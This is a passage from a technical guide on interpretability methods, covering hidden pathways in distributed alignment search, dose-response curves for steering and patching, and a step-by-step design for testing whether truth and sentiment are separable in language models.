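When truth and sentiment share one variable, distributed alignment search (DAS) might satisfy its training labels through a hidden pathway. The benchmark shows that DAS will use such a pathway when one is available, though it does not test the case where the two concepts share a variable. Liu and Chen trained one-dimensional DAS on models that already contained planted units. The table shows the percentage of successful exchanges that were pathway-dominated, across the three kinds of pathway that push single units out of range.

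| Model | Gender task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 |

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the gender column would thus have been almost no evidence about the normal mechanism. GPT-2 encodes grammatical number strongly, which probably explains why DAS mostly did not use the planted route on the agreement task. DAS made less use of pathways that kept every neuron in range, which dominated 6% to 25% of its successes on the gender task.

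The researchers also tried a restricted version of DAS that could use neither the 32 directions of greatest natural variation nor the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If those directions contain the whole gender signal, any remaining success must come from somewhere else. With visible pathways present, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of gender examples in GPT-2, and the pathways dominated all of those successes. In the Pythia models it succeeded on 14% to 20%, and the pathways dominated 76% to 98% of the successes.

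On the agreement task, restricted DAS succeeded on 16% to 24% of examples in the Pythia models, but hidden pathways dominated in at most about half of those successes. The signal for grammatical number evidently extends beyond the 32 excluded directions. So when a search succeeds in a subspace meant to exclude the concept, it may have found either a hidden pathway or more of the genuine signal.

### Do ordinary models show the same pattern?

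A planted pathway shows what happens when a hidden route exists, but not how often training creates one. Liu and Chen therefore ran HPC on unmodified models and counted the successes that scored above 1. A score above 1 means that activity outside the natural range supplied more than a typical natural margin. For whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and DAS, including DAS mixed with random directions, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in any model and task, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B.

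Restricted DAS gave more mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples after excluding only the direction of greatest variation and the usual DAS direction, but none of its 2,232 successes exceeded the threshold. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' argument that a genuine signal can have parts in unexpected directions.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same exclusions, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task scored above 1. All of them came from patches at the final token in layer 20 that drove normally active neurons beyond their usual range. These patches were also 2.5 to 7 times further from natural activations, by the local-component measure, than whole-activation patches at the same site, so distance would have given some warning here.

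Liu and Chen describe these only as candidates. An unmodified model has no switch that turns a hidden pathway off, so they can't confirm that such a pathway produced the answer. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping, which would make the lost margin a poor measure of how much the decision depended on unusual activity.

The low rates elsewhere are also evidence against only some kinds of wrong-mechanism success. Liu and Chen tested the threshold on known wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted units. It caught 80% to 94% of them when single units left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unnatural. The models could therefore rely on unusual combinations quite often without raising the count. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, and only every second layer in the two largest models, so it would miss a route through attention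 or through another token.

These rates do not contradict Makelov and colleagues either, because Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, whereas the illusion in GPT-2 arose from patching the hidden activations of an MLP.

### Two ways to train better interventions

Rather than detect bad patches afterwards, a researcher can try to train DAS to avoid them. Grant and colleagues use the counterfactual latent loss, which pulls each patched activation towards natural activations with the values it is supposed to have. Suppose the base is "Happily, Rome is in Italy" and the exchange makes truth false. The result should resemble the activation for a warm falsehood, such as "Happily, Rome is in Spain". The target h_CL is the average activation over natural inputs of that kind, and the loss is

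L_CL = ½‖h' − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h', h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. Training minimises L_DAS + εL_CL, where ε is the weight of L_CL.

In the Alpaca experiment, small values of ε brought the patched activations closer to the natural distribution without reducing IIA. Grant and colleagues also tried a version that applies the loss separately within each variable's subspace and omits the usual DAS loss. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 along the two relevant dimensions, while IIA stayed above 99%. Alignments trained this way also transferred better to classes they had not seen, although this was in a very small network.

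The loss needs natural examples of every combination that an exchange can create. The Alpaca dataset had few, so Grant and colleagues generated a matching input for each exchange. If the two concepts always vary together, no input has the mixed combinations, so there are no examples to average. The average can also be a poor target, as it would be for class A in the four-coordinate circuit.

A more basic problem is that the loss reduces distance at the patched site, and that distance predicted wrong-mechanism successes poorly in the benchmark. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways.

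Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in the later layers, measured in each layer by how far the MLP activations lie outside the main principal components of natural runs that give the intended answer. On GPT-2's gender task, with the three visible kinds of pathway, the penalty cut the pathway-dominated share of DAS successes from 98.5–100% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so in most cases DAS found another direction that changed the answer through the model's own computation.

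The penalty helps only when DAS has a genuine route to use instead. When the researchers excluded the main gender directions, the penalty lowered the success rate, but 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still came mainly from planted units. DAS also lacks a genuine route in a separability test if the network has only one variable for truth and sentiment. The experiment also doesn't show whether the penalty works on unusual combinations of neurons, because DAS did not rely on them in these runs even without the penalty. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

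### Side effects remain untested

Half of the benchmark's planted units push the output in random directions, which may well disturb other concepts, but Liu and Chen measure only whether a patch produces the intended answer, using the log-odds between the two answers. Their scores therefore don't show how well HPC would identify a side effect that comes from a hidden pathway.

Researchers could adapt the method by measuring the second concept with and without clamping. Suppose exchanging truth lowers the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2. If clamping the later neurons to their natural range removes most of that drop, the drop probably depended on activity outside that range. If the drop remains, it may reflect how the model normally handles the two concepts, or an unnatural combination of activations that clamping can't remove.

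The researcher would also need to measure each neuron's natural range on warm falsehoods alone. If most false statements are cold, a warm one might take a neuron outside its range for false statements in general, even if no hidden pathway is involved. Measuring the narrower range requires enough warm falsehoods, which are scarce whenever the two concepts are strongly correlated in ordinary text.

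## How does the size of an intervention change its apparent side effects?

Repeating an intervention with a smaller step is a simpler way than clamping neurons to check whether a side effect depends on unnatural activity. Some side effects shrink in proportion to the step, while others nearly vanish, and researchers can't distinguish the two from a single measurement at a large step. They therefore vary the size, or dose, of the intervention and plot each effect against it to get a dose-response curve.

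### A term that grows with the square of the dose

For a small step of size α along v, the off-target effect on concept B is proportional to α. A larger step adds a term for curvature:

g_B(h + αv) − g_B(h) ≈ α v·∇g_B + ½α² vᵀHv

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the readout, and it describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. A step five times as long multiplies the first-order term by 5 and the second-order term by 25.

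In this invented example, one unit of α is a typical difference between real inputs. The off-target effect is 0.1 at one unit and 1.8 at five, which fits the curve 0.035α + 0.065α². The on-target effect rises from 2.0 to 6.0 over the same range, which fits 2.2α − 0.2α². These two curves give the values in the row for a dose of 3.

| Dose α | Off-target effect | Off-target effect per unit | On-target effect | Off-target ÷ on-target |
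|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 4.8 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.36 | 6.0 | 0.30 |

The off-target curve has an initial slope of 0.035. A researcher who tests only a dose of five units and divides the off-target effect by the dose gets 0.36, about ten times as much. The ratio of off-target to on-target effect also rises sixfold between one unit and five. Most of this rise comes from the curvature of the off-target curve. If the on-target effect had stayed proportional to the dose, it would have reached 10 at five units, and the ratio would be 0.18. The rest of the rise comes from the on-target effect levelling off.

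Two measurements can't show that the curve is quadratic, because a curve with two free coefficients fits any two points. It helps to also measure a step in the opposite direction, where the fitted curve gives an off-target effect of 0.03 at α = −1. The local slope is half the difference between the effects at α = 1 and α = −1, or (0.10 − 0.03)/2 = 0.035, because the squared term is the same in both directions and cancels.

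### Where the curvature comes from

**Activation functions.** Suppose the off-target effect grows by 0.1 per unit of dose up to a dose of 3, where a ReLU switches on, and by 0.75 per unit after that. This also gives 0.1 at a dose of 1 and 1.8 at a dose of 5. At a dose of 3 it gives 0.30, whereas the quadratic curve gives 0.69, so measuring there would distinguish the two explanations. Averaging over many prompts can hide the difference, because ReLUs that switch on at different doses can average out to a smooth curve.

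The benchmark with planted pathways contains thresholds of this kind by design. Liu and Chen trained DAS on unmodified models, then planted the units and applied the same directions, multiplying each exchange by a random factor between 0.2 and 4. For the three kinds of pathway that push single neurons out of range, the planted units supplied most of the margin in 39% to 63% of the successes on the gender task in the two Pythia models. These units were absent when DAS was trained, so overshooting probably switched them on.

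In models without planted units, large steps almost never had this effect on the intended answer, even when Liu and Chen multiplied mean-difference patches by up to 5.

**Normalisation.** Transformers rescale the activation before each layer reads it, which keeps its overall size roughly fixed. If one component grows, all the others must shrink. Suppose an activation has the value 0 along v and 10 along a perpendicular direction that carries concept B, and the network divides by the length before reading B:

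| Step along v | Activation | Length | B after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 10) | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1, 10) | 10.05 | 0.995 |
| 5 | (5, 10) | 11.2 | 0.89 |
| 20 | (20, 10) | 22.4 | 0.45 |

A step of 1 lowers B by half a percent, and a step of 5 lowers it by more than 10%. The two directions are at right angles and the readout uses only B's direction, so this side effect would appear for any other concept too and isn't evidence of how the network relates these two.

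A probability can't exceed 1, so an on-target effect measured in probabilities saturates while the off-target effect can still grow. Suppose both concepts in the first example start at a probability of 0.5 and the effects in the table are changes in log-odds. At one unit, the target's probability rises by 0.38 and the other concept's by 0.025, a ratio of 0.07. At five units, the increases are 0.50 and 0.36, a ratio of 0.72. The ratio at five units is only 0.30 in log-odds, so the apparent loss of selectivity depends partly on whether effects are measured in probabilities or log-odds.

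### What theory predicts about steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives these curves for a simplified language model. The model assigns each text a vector, from which a linear layer computes a score for each possible next word, and it reproduces the word frequencies of its training data exactly. Each concept is a set of words, and no word belongs to more than one concept. The steering vector is computed in the usual way, by subtracting the average vector of texts without the target concept from the average vector of texts with it.

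In this model, steering changes the probability p(z) of each word z to

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z') e^(αM(z'))

M(z) is the average log-probability of the word z after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it. It is positive for words that belong to the target concept and negative for all others. As the size of the intervention, α, increases, a word's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of the words the model predicts at that α. That average also increases with α, so most words first gain probability and then lose it.

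An invented example with four words shows this. The target concept is joy, and its words are "ecstatic" (M = 3) and "happy" (M = 1). The other two words are "calm" (M = −0.5) and "grim" (M = −2).

| α | ecstatic | happy | calm | grim | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
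| 2 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Steering towards joy makes "calm" more likely at a dose of 0.5 and less likely at a dose of 1, so even the sign of a side effect can depend on the dose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of words outside the target concept always peak at lower doses than those of words inside it. The total probability of the target concept's words follows an S-shaped curve as the dose increases, levelling off near 1.

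The log-odds between any two words, by contrast, change by exactly α times the difference in their M values, so all the curvature in the table comes from converting scores to probabilities. In a real transformer, the layers after the steered one can also make the log-odds nonlinear in α.

Overall performance follows a different curve. The paper measures it by cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving low probability to the word that actually comes next, which rises in proportion to α² for small doses. The increase has no term proportional to α because training has already brought cross-entropy to its minimum, where the slope is zero. A dose of 0.2 units therefore raises cross-entropy about a twenty-fifth as much as a dose of one unit.

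This result doesn't carry over to a particular second concept, such as sentiment. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average penalty over all words, but it doesn't minimise how positive the model sounds. Steering along a truth direction can therefore change sentiment in proportion to the intervention's size, α, while barely changing the cross-entropy.

In a real transformer, the steering vector dominates the normalised activation at very large doses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the word scores then approach a limit that depends only on the steering vector. Cross-entropy therefore levels off, but only because the model has stopped responding to the prompt. Off-target effects must also level off, at values that don't describe how the model handles real text.

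### Tests on eleven models

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They steered twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. To estimate how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at each steering strength and used another language model, Gemma 3 12B, to classify whether each continuation expressed the concept.

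Word probabilities mostly rose and fell as predicted. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the dose moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large doses. Concept presence followed an S-shaped curve more often than not. The exceptions were most common when the researchers steered early layers or harder concepts such as lying.

One exception turned out to be a measurement error. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of evil rose early, dipped, and then rose again. The early outputs contained words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge model counted as evil because its instructions were to accept any word linked to the concept. After the researchers added examples of related ideas that should not count, the early rise largely disappeared.

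For a separability test, this error is worse than ordinary noise because the judge scored a side effect on sadness as the intended effect on evil. This inflates the on-target effect at low doses and makes the ratio of off-target to on-target effect look lower than it is.

Sampled text can also hide side effects. As Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out, a concept's words may become several times more likely and still be too rare to appear in a few dozen samples. The side effect then seems to start abruptly at some larger intervention size, although the probabilities were already changing at smaller sizes.

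The intended effect of steering can soon stop growing as the intervention gets stronger. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, such as one to use bulleted lists and one to use numbered lists. They then steered the model towards obeying the developer. Among coherent replies, the share that obeyed the developer rose from 13% without steering to 40% at a steering strength of α = 5, 46% at α = 6 and 53% at α = 7. It then levelled off, and by α = 10 the model was repeating itself badly.

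Counting only coherent replies was important because, with another steering direction, 28% of replies appeared to obey the developer even though 98% of all replies in that setting were repetition loops. But at doses that break most replies, the score covers only the few that remain coherent. Two of the eight combinations of instructions hardly responded at any dose, which the average doesn't show. The study didn't track unrelated concepts, so we don't know how the steps beyond α = 7 affected them.

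### Distant inputs and interaction effects

With activation patching, the researcher doesn't choose a number α, but the size of the intervention still varies because some source inputs differ from the base more than others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects the result by comparing two experiments on one pair of inputs. One inserts a component's source value into the base run, and the other inserts its base value into the source run. If the component's contribution simply added to everything else, both experiments would change the readout by the same amount. The difference between the two changes is the interaction effect.

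Model B, in which a statement counts as positive only if it is both warm and true, has a large interaction. Making "Happily, Rome is in Italy" false changes its sentiment from 1 to 0, but making "Sadly, Rome is in Spain" true leaves its sentiment at 0 because the wording is still cold. Exchanging truth between the two statements therefore has an effect of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, so the interaction is 1.

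Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit for any smooth readout:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × maximum curvature

Here δ_M is the difference between the two inputs in the patched component, and δ_B is their difference in everything that bypasses it. Halving both differences cuts the limit to a quarter. If the later computation is linear over the relevant range, the interaction is zero however large the differences are.

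To test this, they patched six attention heads in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, moving each head's output gradually from its original value to its value on the source input. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, rather than to its square, because they changed only δ_M and held the rest of the input pair fixed.

The interaction can be as large as the effect itself. For one head that copies the correct name, patching changed the score difference between the names by 2.6 in one direction and 0.3 in the other. The researchers also ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by importance in both directions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation fell to about 0.51 when the source input had unrelated names in place of all the originals, and was 0.15 for the same change in GPT-2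 medium.

Using more similar inputs makes each result easier to interpret, but it can hide real dependence and restricts the result to a narrower set of contexts. When the source only swapped the two names, the interactions nearly vanished, and four heads that detect repeated names lost most of their measured importance. Those heads matter only in combination with others, just as truth affects sentiment in Model B only when the wording is warm.

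A patching method that is selective in an artificial network may be much less selective in a trained one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. In 99 of them, there was practically no interaction for any component or pair of inputs, partly because the compiler puts each variable in a subspace perpendicular to the others.

### Choosing a unit of dose

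We can interpret a coefficient's size only if we know what it multiplies, so the following values can't be compared directly. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, α goes up to 200 when v is the raw difference between two averages, and up to 2,000 when v has length one. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tried eight coefficients from 1 to 100 and settled on 10 and −10. Mueller and colleagues set features to five times their maximum.

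Suppose a truth direction has natural values that cluster around 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster, and that activations have a length of about 40. A step of 4 along this direction then has four different sizes:

| Unit | Size of the step | What the unit hides |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the class means | 1 | Spread within each class |
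| Standard deviation over all statements | 1.9 | Gaps between the clusters |
| Standard deviation within one class | 8 | Distance between the classes |
| Length of the activation | 10% | Natural variation along this direction |

The gap between class means is a suitable unit of dose for a concept with two values, because a dose of 1 turns a typical false statement into a typical true one. But the gap doesn't show whether the classes overlap. If the standard deviation within each class were 4 instead of 0.5, many false statements would have higher values than the average true one. Braun found steering less reliable for behaviours whose classes were poorly separated in this way. Even with good separation, adding a full gap to a statement that is already true raises its value to 6, which no statement reaches.

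The standard deviation suits a graded concept, such as the strength of an emotion, and makes doses comparable between directions. It can be misleading when the activations form two clusters, such as one for true statements and one for false. A step of one overall standard deviation from the average true statement lands almost exactly at 0, midway between the clusters, where there are no natural activations. A step twice as large can be more natural, because it lands near the average false statement. The standard deviation also depends on which texts the researcher uses, since film reviews vary more in sentiment than instruction manuals do.

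Measuring an intervention's size as a fraction of the activation's length shows how much normalisation will shrink the activation's other components. It also helps when comparing layers, because activations usually get longer as later layers add to them. But most of that length may come from components that are the same for every input. For example, if an activation has length 40 and the standard deviation along some direction is only 0.1, a step of 10% of the length is 40 standard deviations.

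For a concept with two values, the most natural unit to start with is the gap between their mean activations, with the other units as checks. Interventions much smaller than one gap show the local slope, but that slope doesn't necessarily settle whether the concepts are separable. Changing a statement from true to false is a step of about one gap, so a side effect that appears only near the end of that step may still be part of how the model treats real falsehoods. This reasoning doesn't apply to a side effect that appears only at five gaps, well beyond the size of the real change.

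### Does an interchange avoid the problem?

The size of an interchange depends on the pair of inputs, so a base activation that is already close to the source moves only a little. Steering by a fixed α moves every activation the same distance, including those already at the end of the natural range.

An intermediate method sets the value along v to a fixed target instead of adding a fixed amount. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared it with ordinary steering at matched strengths. The best results were almost identical, 52% and 53%, but setting the value kept the text more coherent at extreme strengths.

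An interchange guarantees a natural value only along v. Suppose sentiment and formality both have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The base has −1.5 on both and the source has 1.5 on both. Exchanging sentiment alone gives (1.5, −1.5). Each value is an ordinary 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, but the difference between them is 3. Natural differences have a standard deviation of only 0.45, so this one is almost 7 standard deviations from the mean.

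The misleading diagonal patch that Makelov and colleagues describe is an extreme case. It moves the activation along the dormant axis, which doesn't vary on real statements, so the change along that axis can't be measured in natural standard deviations. The intervention still looks normal in size because the value along the diagonal is exactly the source's.

A dose-response curve would not reveal the problem with this patch either. In the two-dimensional example, the full patch lowers truth by 2 and sentiment by 1, and a tenth of the exchange lowers them by 0.2 and 0.1. The ratio of off-target to on-target effect is 0.5 at every dose, as it would be if the network really entangled the two concepts. Reducing the dose removes side effects caused by curvature or thresholds, but not those caused by a direction that the network never uses on natural inputs and that affects the output linearly.

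## How should a separability test be designed?

A side effect can come from entanglement, a correct inference, an oversized step or a hidden pathway. No single measurement distinguishes all four, so a researcher needs to plan several together before the experiment starts. The steps below are in the order a researcher would take them, with truth and sentiment as the two concepts.

### 1. Cross the two concepts in the inputs

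To test whether truth and sentiment are separable, the researcher writes each statement in four versions: true and warm, true and cold, false and warm, and false and cold. Truth and sentiment are then uncorrelated, so subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gives a direction that doesn't reflect a difference in tone. The four versions also include every combination that patching can create, so the researcher can compare each patched run with an ordinary one.

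Source inputs should be real statements too. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of removing information from a prompt: replacing the key words with similar ones, and adding random noise to their vectors. When they patched groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect on factual recall was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words. Noise also disrupted attention in GPT-2 small. The heads that copy a name in the "Mary and John" task normally give the right name 0.58 of their attention, but with noise they gave it 0.26 and gave the wrong name 0.21. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words whenever possible.

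Grant and colleagues found that patches often create unnatural activations, even with real sources. The researcher should therefore report how far the patched activations are from natural ones and, for comparison, how far two natural samples are from each other.

### 2. Fit the directions on one set of inputs and test them on another

*CausalGym*, a benchmark by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), contains 29 English grammar tasks, such as choosing "is" after "The author near the senators" and "are" after "The authors near the senators". For each task, the researchers used 400 pairs of sentences to find a direction and 100 different pairs to test it. Using different pairs exposes a method that has only memorised its training pairs, but it doesn't test whether the direction works on other templates, because all the pairs in a task share the same ones.

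A direction can also depend on the prompt's format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as being antonyms. They computed vectors from the attention heads that most affected the model's answers. For the same relation, the vectors from open questions and from multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal.

They then gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt that would normally lead it to translate "salty" into French, and steered it towards antonyms. The vector from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice questions instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Vectors from a different set of heads, chosen because their outputs grouped prompts by relation regardless of format, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in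 all three formats tested. These vectors usually had weaker effects when the format stayed the same, but their effects were more consistent across formats.

A test that uses only one format can't detect format as an off-target concept. If a researcher finds a truth direction with true-or-false questions, the test set should include other kinds of question and preferably another language.

### 3. Read out behaviour as well as probes

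For truth, the main readout can be the log-odds of "true" over "false", and for sentiment, the log-odds of "positive" over "negative". Probes add information about layers before the answer, but the researcher must train them on crossed data too. Otherwise a sentiment probe may partly rely on truth, so its score will change even when only truth has changed.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. The contributions of a transformer's components roughly add up in the logits but not in the probabilities. Raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability.

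A probability near zero can also hide an effect. Zhang and Nanda looked for attention heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. After they corrupted the prompt, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. One head already known to be harmful lowered it by 0.022, just short of their detection threshold of 0.027. They detected the same head when they used the logit difference as the metric. The same problem arises in a separability test when a cold statement already makes "positive" very unlikely.

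The logit difference has a weakness too, because it changes when damage makes the model less certain of everything. The crossed inputs help distinguish this damage from a real shift in sentiment. If the sentiment log-odds are +2 for warm statements and −2 for cold ones, general damage moves both towards zero, while a real shift towards negative sentiment lowers both. The researcher should therefore keep the sign of every effect and report warm and cold statements separately.

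### 4. Decide in advance how small a side effect counts as none

A non-significant difference doesn't rule out a side effect. Suppose exchanging truth changes the sentiment log-odds by −0.3 on average over 20 statements, with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% confidence interval, −0.77 to 0.17, includes zero but also −0.7, which would be a substantial side effect. With 10,000 statements and the same standard deviation, a change of −0.05 would be highly significant but still too small to matter.

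An equivalence test addresses both problems. The researcher sets a margin, the largest side effect they would call negligible, and tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests at the 5% level, which amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. With a margin of 0.4, the experiment on 10,000 statements passes, but the experiment on 20 fails because its 90% interval reaches −0.69.

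These experiments have no standard margin. One reasonable choice is 10% of the natural difference between warm and cold statements, although an engineer who edits a medical chatbot might need a stricter one. The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to fit almost any side effect. The researcher also has to set in advance the smallest on-target effect that the test will accept, such as 80% of the natural difference between true and false statements.

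The four versions of one fact are not independent observations, so the interval should be based on the number of facts, not the number of statements. Each group also needs its own test, because a rise for cold statements could cancel a fall for warm ones.

### 5. Exchange each concept in turn, with four kinds of source

The researcher exchanges truth and measures sentiment, then exchanges sentiment and measures truth, because the dependence may run only one way. Each exchange needs sources that differ from the base in different respects. For the base "Happily, Rome is in Italy" and an exchange of truth, they could be:

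| Source | Compared with the base | What a change in sentiment would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "Happily, Cairo is in Egypt" | Same truth, same tone | The exchange itself disturbs the model |
| "Sadly, Cairo is in Egypt" | Same truth, different tone | The patched component also carries tone |
| "Happily, Cairo is in Peru" | Different truth, same tone | Sentiment depends on truth, or the step disturbs the model |
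| "Sadly, Cairo is in Peru" | Different truth, different tone | Copied tone, a dependence on truth, or both |

The sources about Egypt serve as controls. They share the base's truth value, so the exchange gives the model no new truth value from which to infer a different sentiment. If the cold statement about Egypt makes the base more negative, the patch must have copied tone along with truth. The warm statement about Peru has no cold tone to copy, so it tests whether changing the truth value alone makes the base more negative. Many experiments use only sources like the cold statement about Peru, which can't show whether the patch copied tone or the model inferred a new sentiment from the changed truth value.

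Even an exchange between two true statements can produce an unnatural activation. Grant and colleagues' proof about exchanging coordinates on a disc supports this, because it concerns two members of the same class. Exchanging with the warm statement about Egypt therefore helps measure how much disturbance comes from recombining activations. It can't replace a control for step size, because two true statements have similar values along the truth direction, so the exchange moves the activation only a little.

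The researcher should also exchange truth in both directions, from true to false and from false to true. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can give very different results, as they do when a model calls a statement positive only if it is both warm and true.

### 6. Confirm that the intended concept changed

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured the on-target and off-target effects of six methods that use probes to edit activations in BERT, an early language model. The test used sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and the property that should stay the same was whether the noun just before the verb ("keys") was singular or plural.

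They scored each edit with separate probes, trained on different sentences in which the two properties were independent:

completeness = probability that the probe gives the intended value after the edit

selectivity = 1 − (change in the probe's probabilities for the other property) / (largest possible change)

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose the probe gives "keys" a 0.7 probability of being plural before the edit and 0.5 after it. The change is 0.2 and the largest possible change is 0.7, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.7 = 0.71. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness near 0, so its reliability is also near 0. Such an edit would score about 48 out of 100 on RAVEL's ordinary average.

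These are results for three of the methods at BERT's final layer, each at the strength that gave it the highest reliability:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other side of linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Moves it along the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
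| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Strong enough edits lowered selectivity for every method. No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient-based methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12.

INLP looks slightly more selective than AlterRep, but it also changes the target much less. A fair comparison of side effects would use intervention strengths at which both methods change the target equally. The same holds for comparing two directions or two models.

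AlterRep replaces a property and INLP removes it. Both use the same linear probes, so the gap in their performance comes from that difference. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal performs badly because every English subject has grammatical number, so an activation with number removed has no natural counterpart. A separability test should likewise replace a true value with a false one instead of erasing truth.

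The selectivity scores are weaker evidence of how BERT separates the two properties. Both properties are forms of grammatical number, so some overlap would be unsurprising. The researchers also deliberately kept the natural correlation between the two nouns in the data used to fit the edits, which may have lowered selectivity. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reports perfect completeness for its own method. This result concerns a probe, so a separability test would still need to check that the model's answers changed.

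### 7. Vary the dose and run controls of equal size

The researcher repeats each exchange at several fractions of its full size, starting well within the natural range, because a side effect that appears only at large sizes may come from curvature or a threshold. Two controls then help show whether any remaining side effect is specific to the two concepts.

A good control for the truth exchange is a step of the same length in a random direction, which shows what any step of that length would do. Arora and colleagues included random directions in CausalGym and found almost no effect, but they exchanged the natural values along those directions, which makes the step very small. If the base and source activations differ by a vector of length 10 in a space with 4,096 dimensions, their typical difference along a random direction is only 10/√4,096, or about 0.16. The test should use at least 19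 random directions. With 19, a truth direction that was no different from the random ones would have the largest side effect of the 20 only 5% of the time.

Measuring a third concept, such as tense, helps detect broad damage. If exchanging truth changes tense as much as it changes sentiment, relative to each concept's natural range, the result is little evidence about the relationship between truth and sentiment in particular. Cho and colleagues used ratings of animal sizes as this kind of control.

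### 8. Relabel the task if a search found the direction

A flexible search such as DAS may succeed whatever the model represents. CausalGym measures this effect with control tasks that keep the sentences but replace the labels with arbitrary words. For example, if the original task calls for "he" or "she", DAS has to make the model produce "dog" or "give" instead. The model is not expected to connect gender with those words, so any success comes from the search.

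Arora and colleagues measured each exchange by its log odds-ratio, the change in the log-odds of the source's answer over the base's. If a model favours "is" over "are" by 9 to 1 before the exchange, and "are" over "is" by 9 to 1 after it, the score is log 81, or 4.4. For each layer they took the best token position, then averaged over layers and tasks. To correct for flexibility, they subtracted the effect on the control task at each site. They call the result selectivity, but it measures something different from the selectivity of Canby and colleagues, because it says nothing about a second concept. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the scores were:

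| Method | Log odds-ratio | After subtracting the control task |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but the correction removed about three quarters of it, leaving it smaller than the effect of either simpler method. DAS also found directions with an effect in an untrained model.

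These control tasks still divide the sentences by gender, so a direction can succeed by linking the model's real gender signal to the outputs "dog" and "give". They mainly test whether a search can connect a real signal to an arbitrary output. For truth and sentiment, the researcher could train DAS to switch between two arbitrary words when truth changes, while keeping the sentiment answer fixed. If this works as well as the real task, DAS's success on the real task is little evidence that the model separates the two concepts.

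### 9. Hold the second concept fixed in later layers

Suppose exchanging truth changes sentiment, and the controls suggest the effect is genuine. The model may store the two concepts in one component, or it may compute sentiment from truth in a later layer. The researcher can distinguish these cases by recording the sentiment component at every later layer of the unpatched run, then exchanging truth again and writing the recorded values back at each of those layers.

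| Truth answer after holding sentiment fixed | Sentiment answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still changed | Back to its original value | Later layers compute sentiment from truth |
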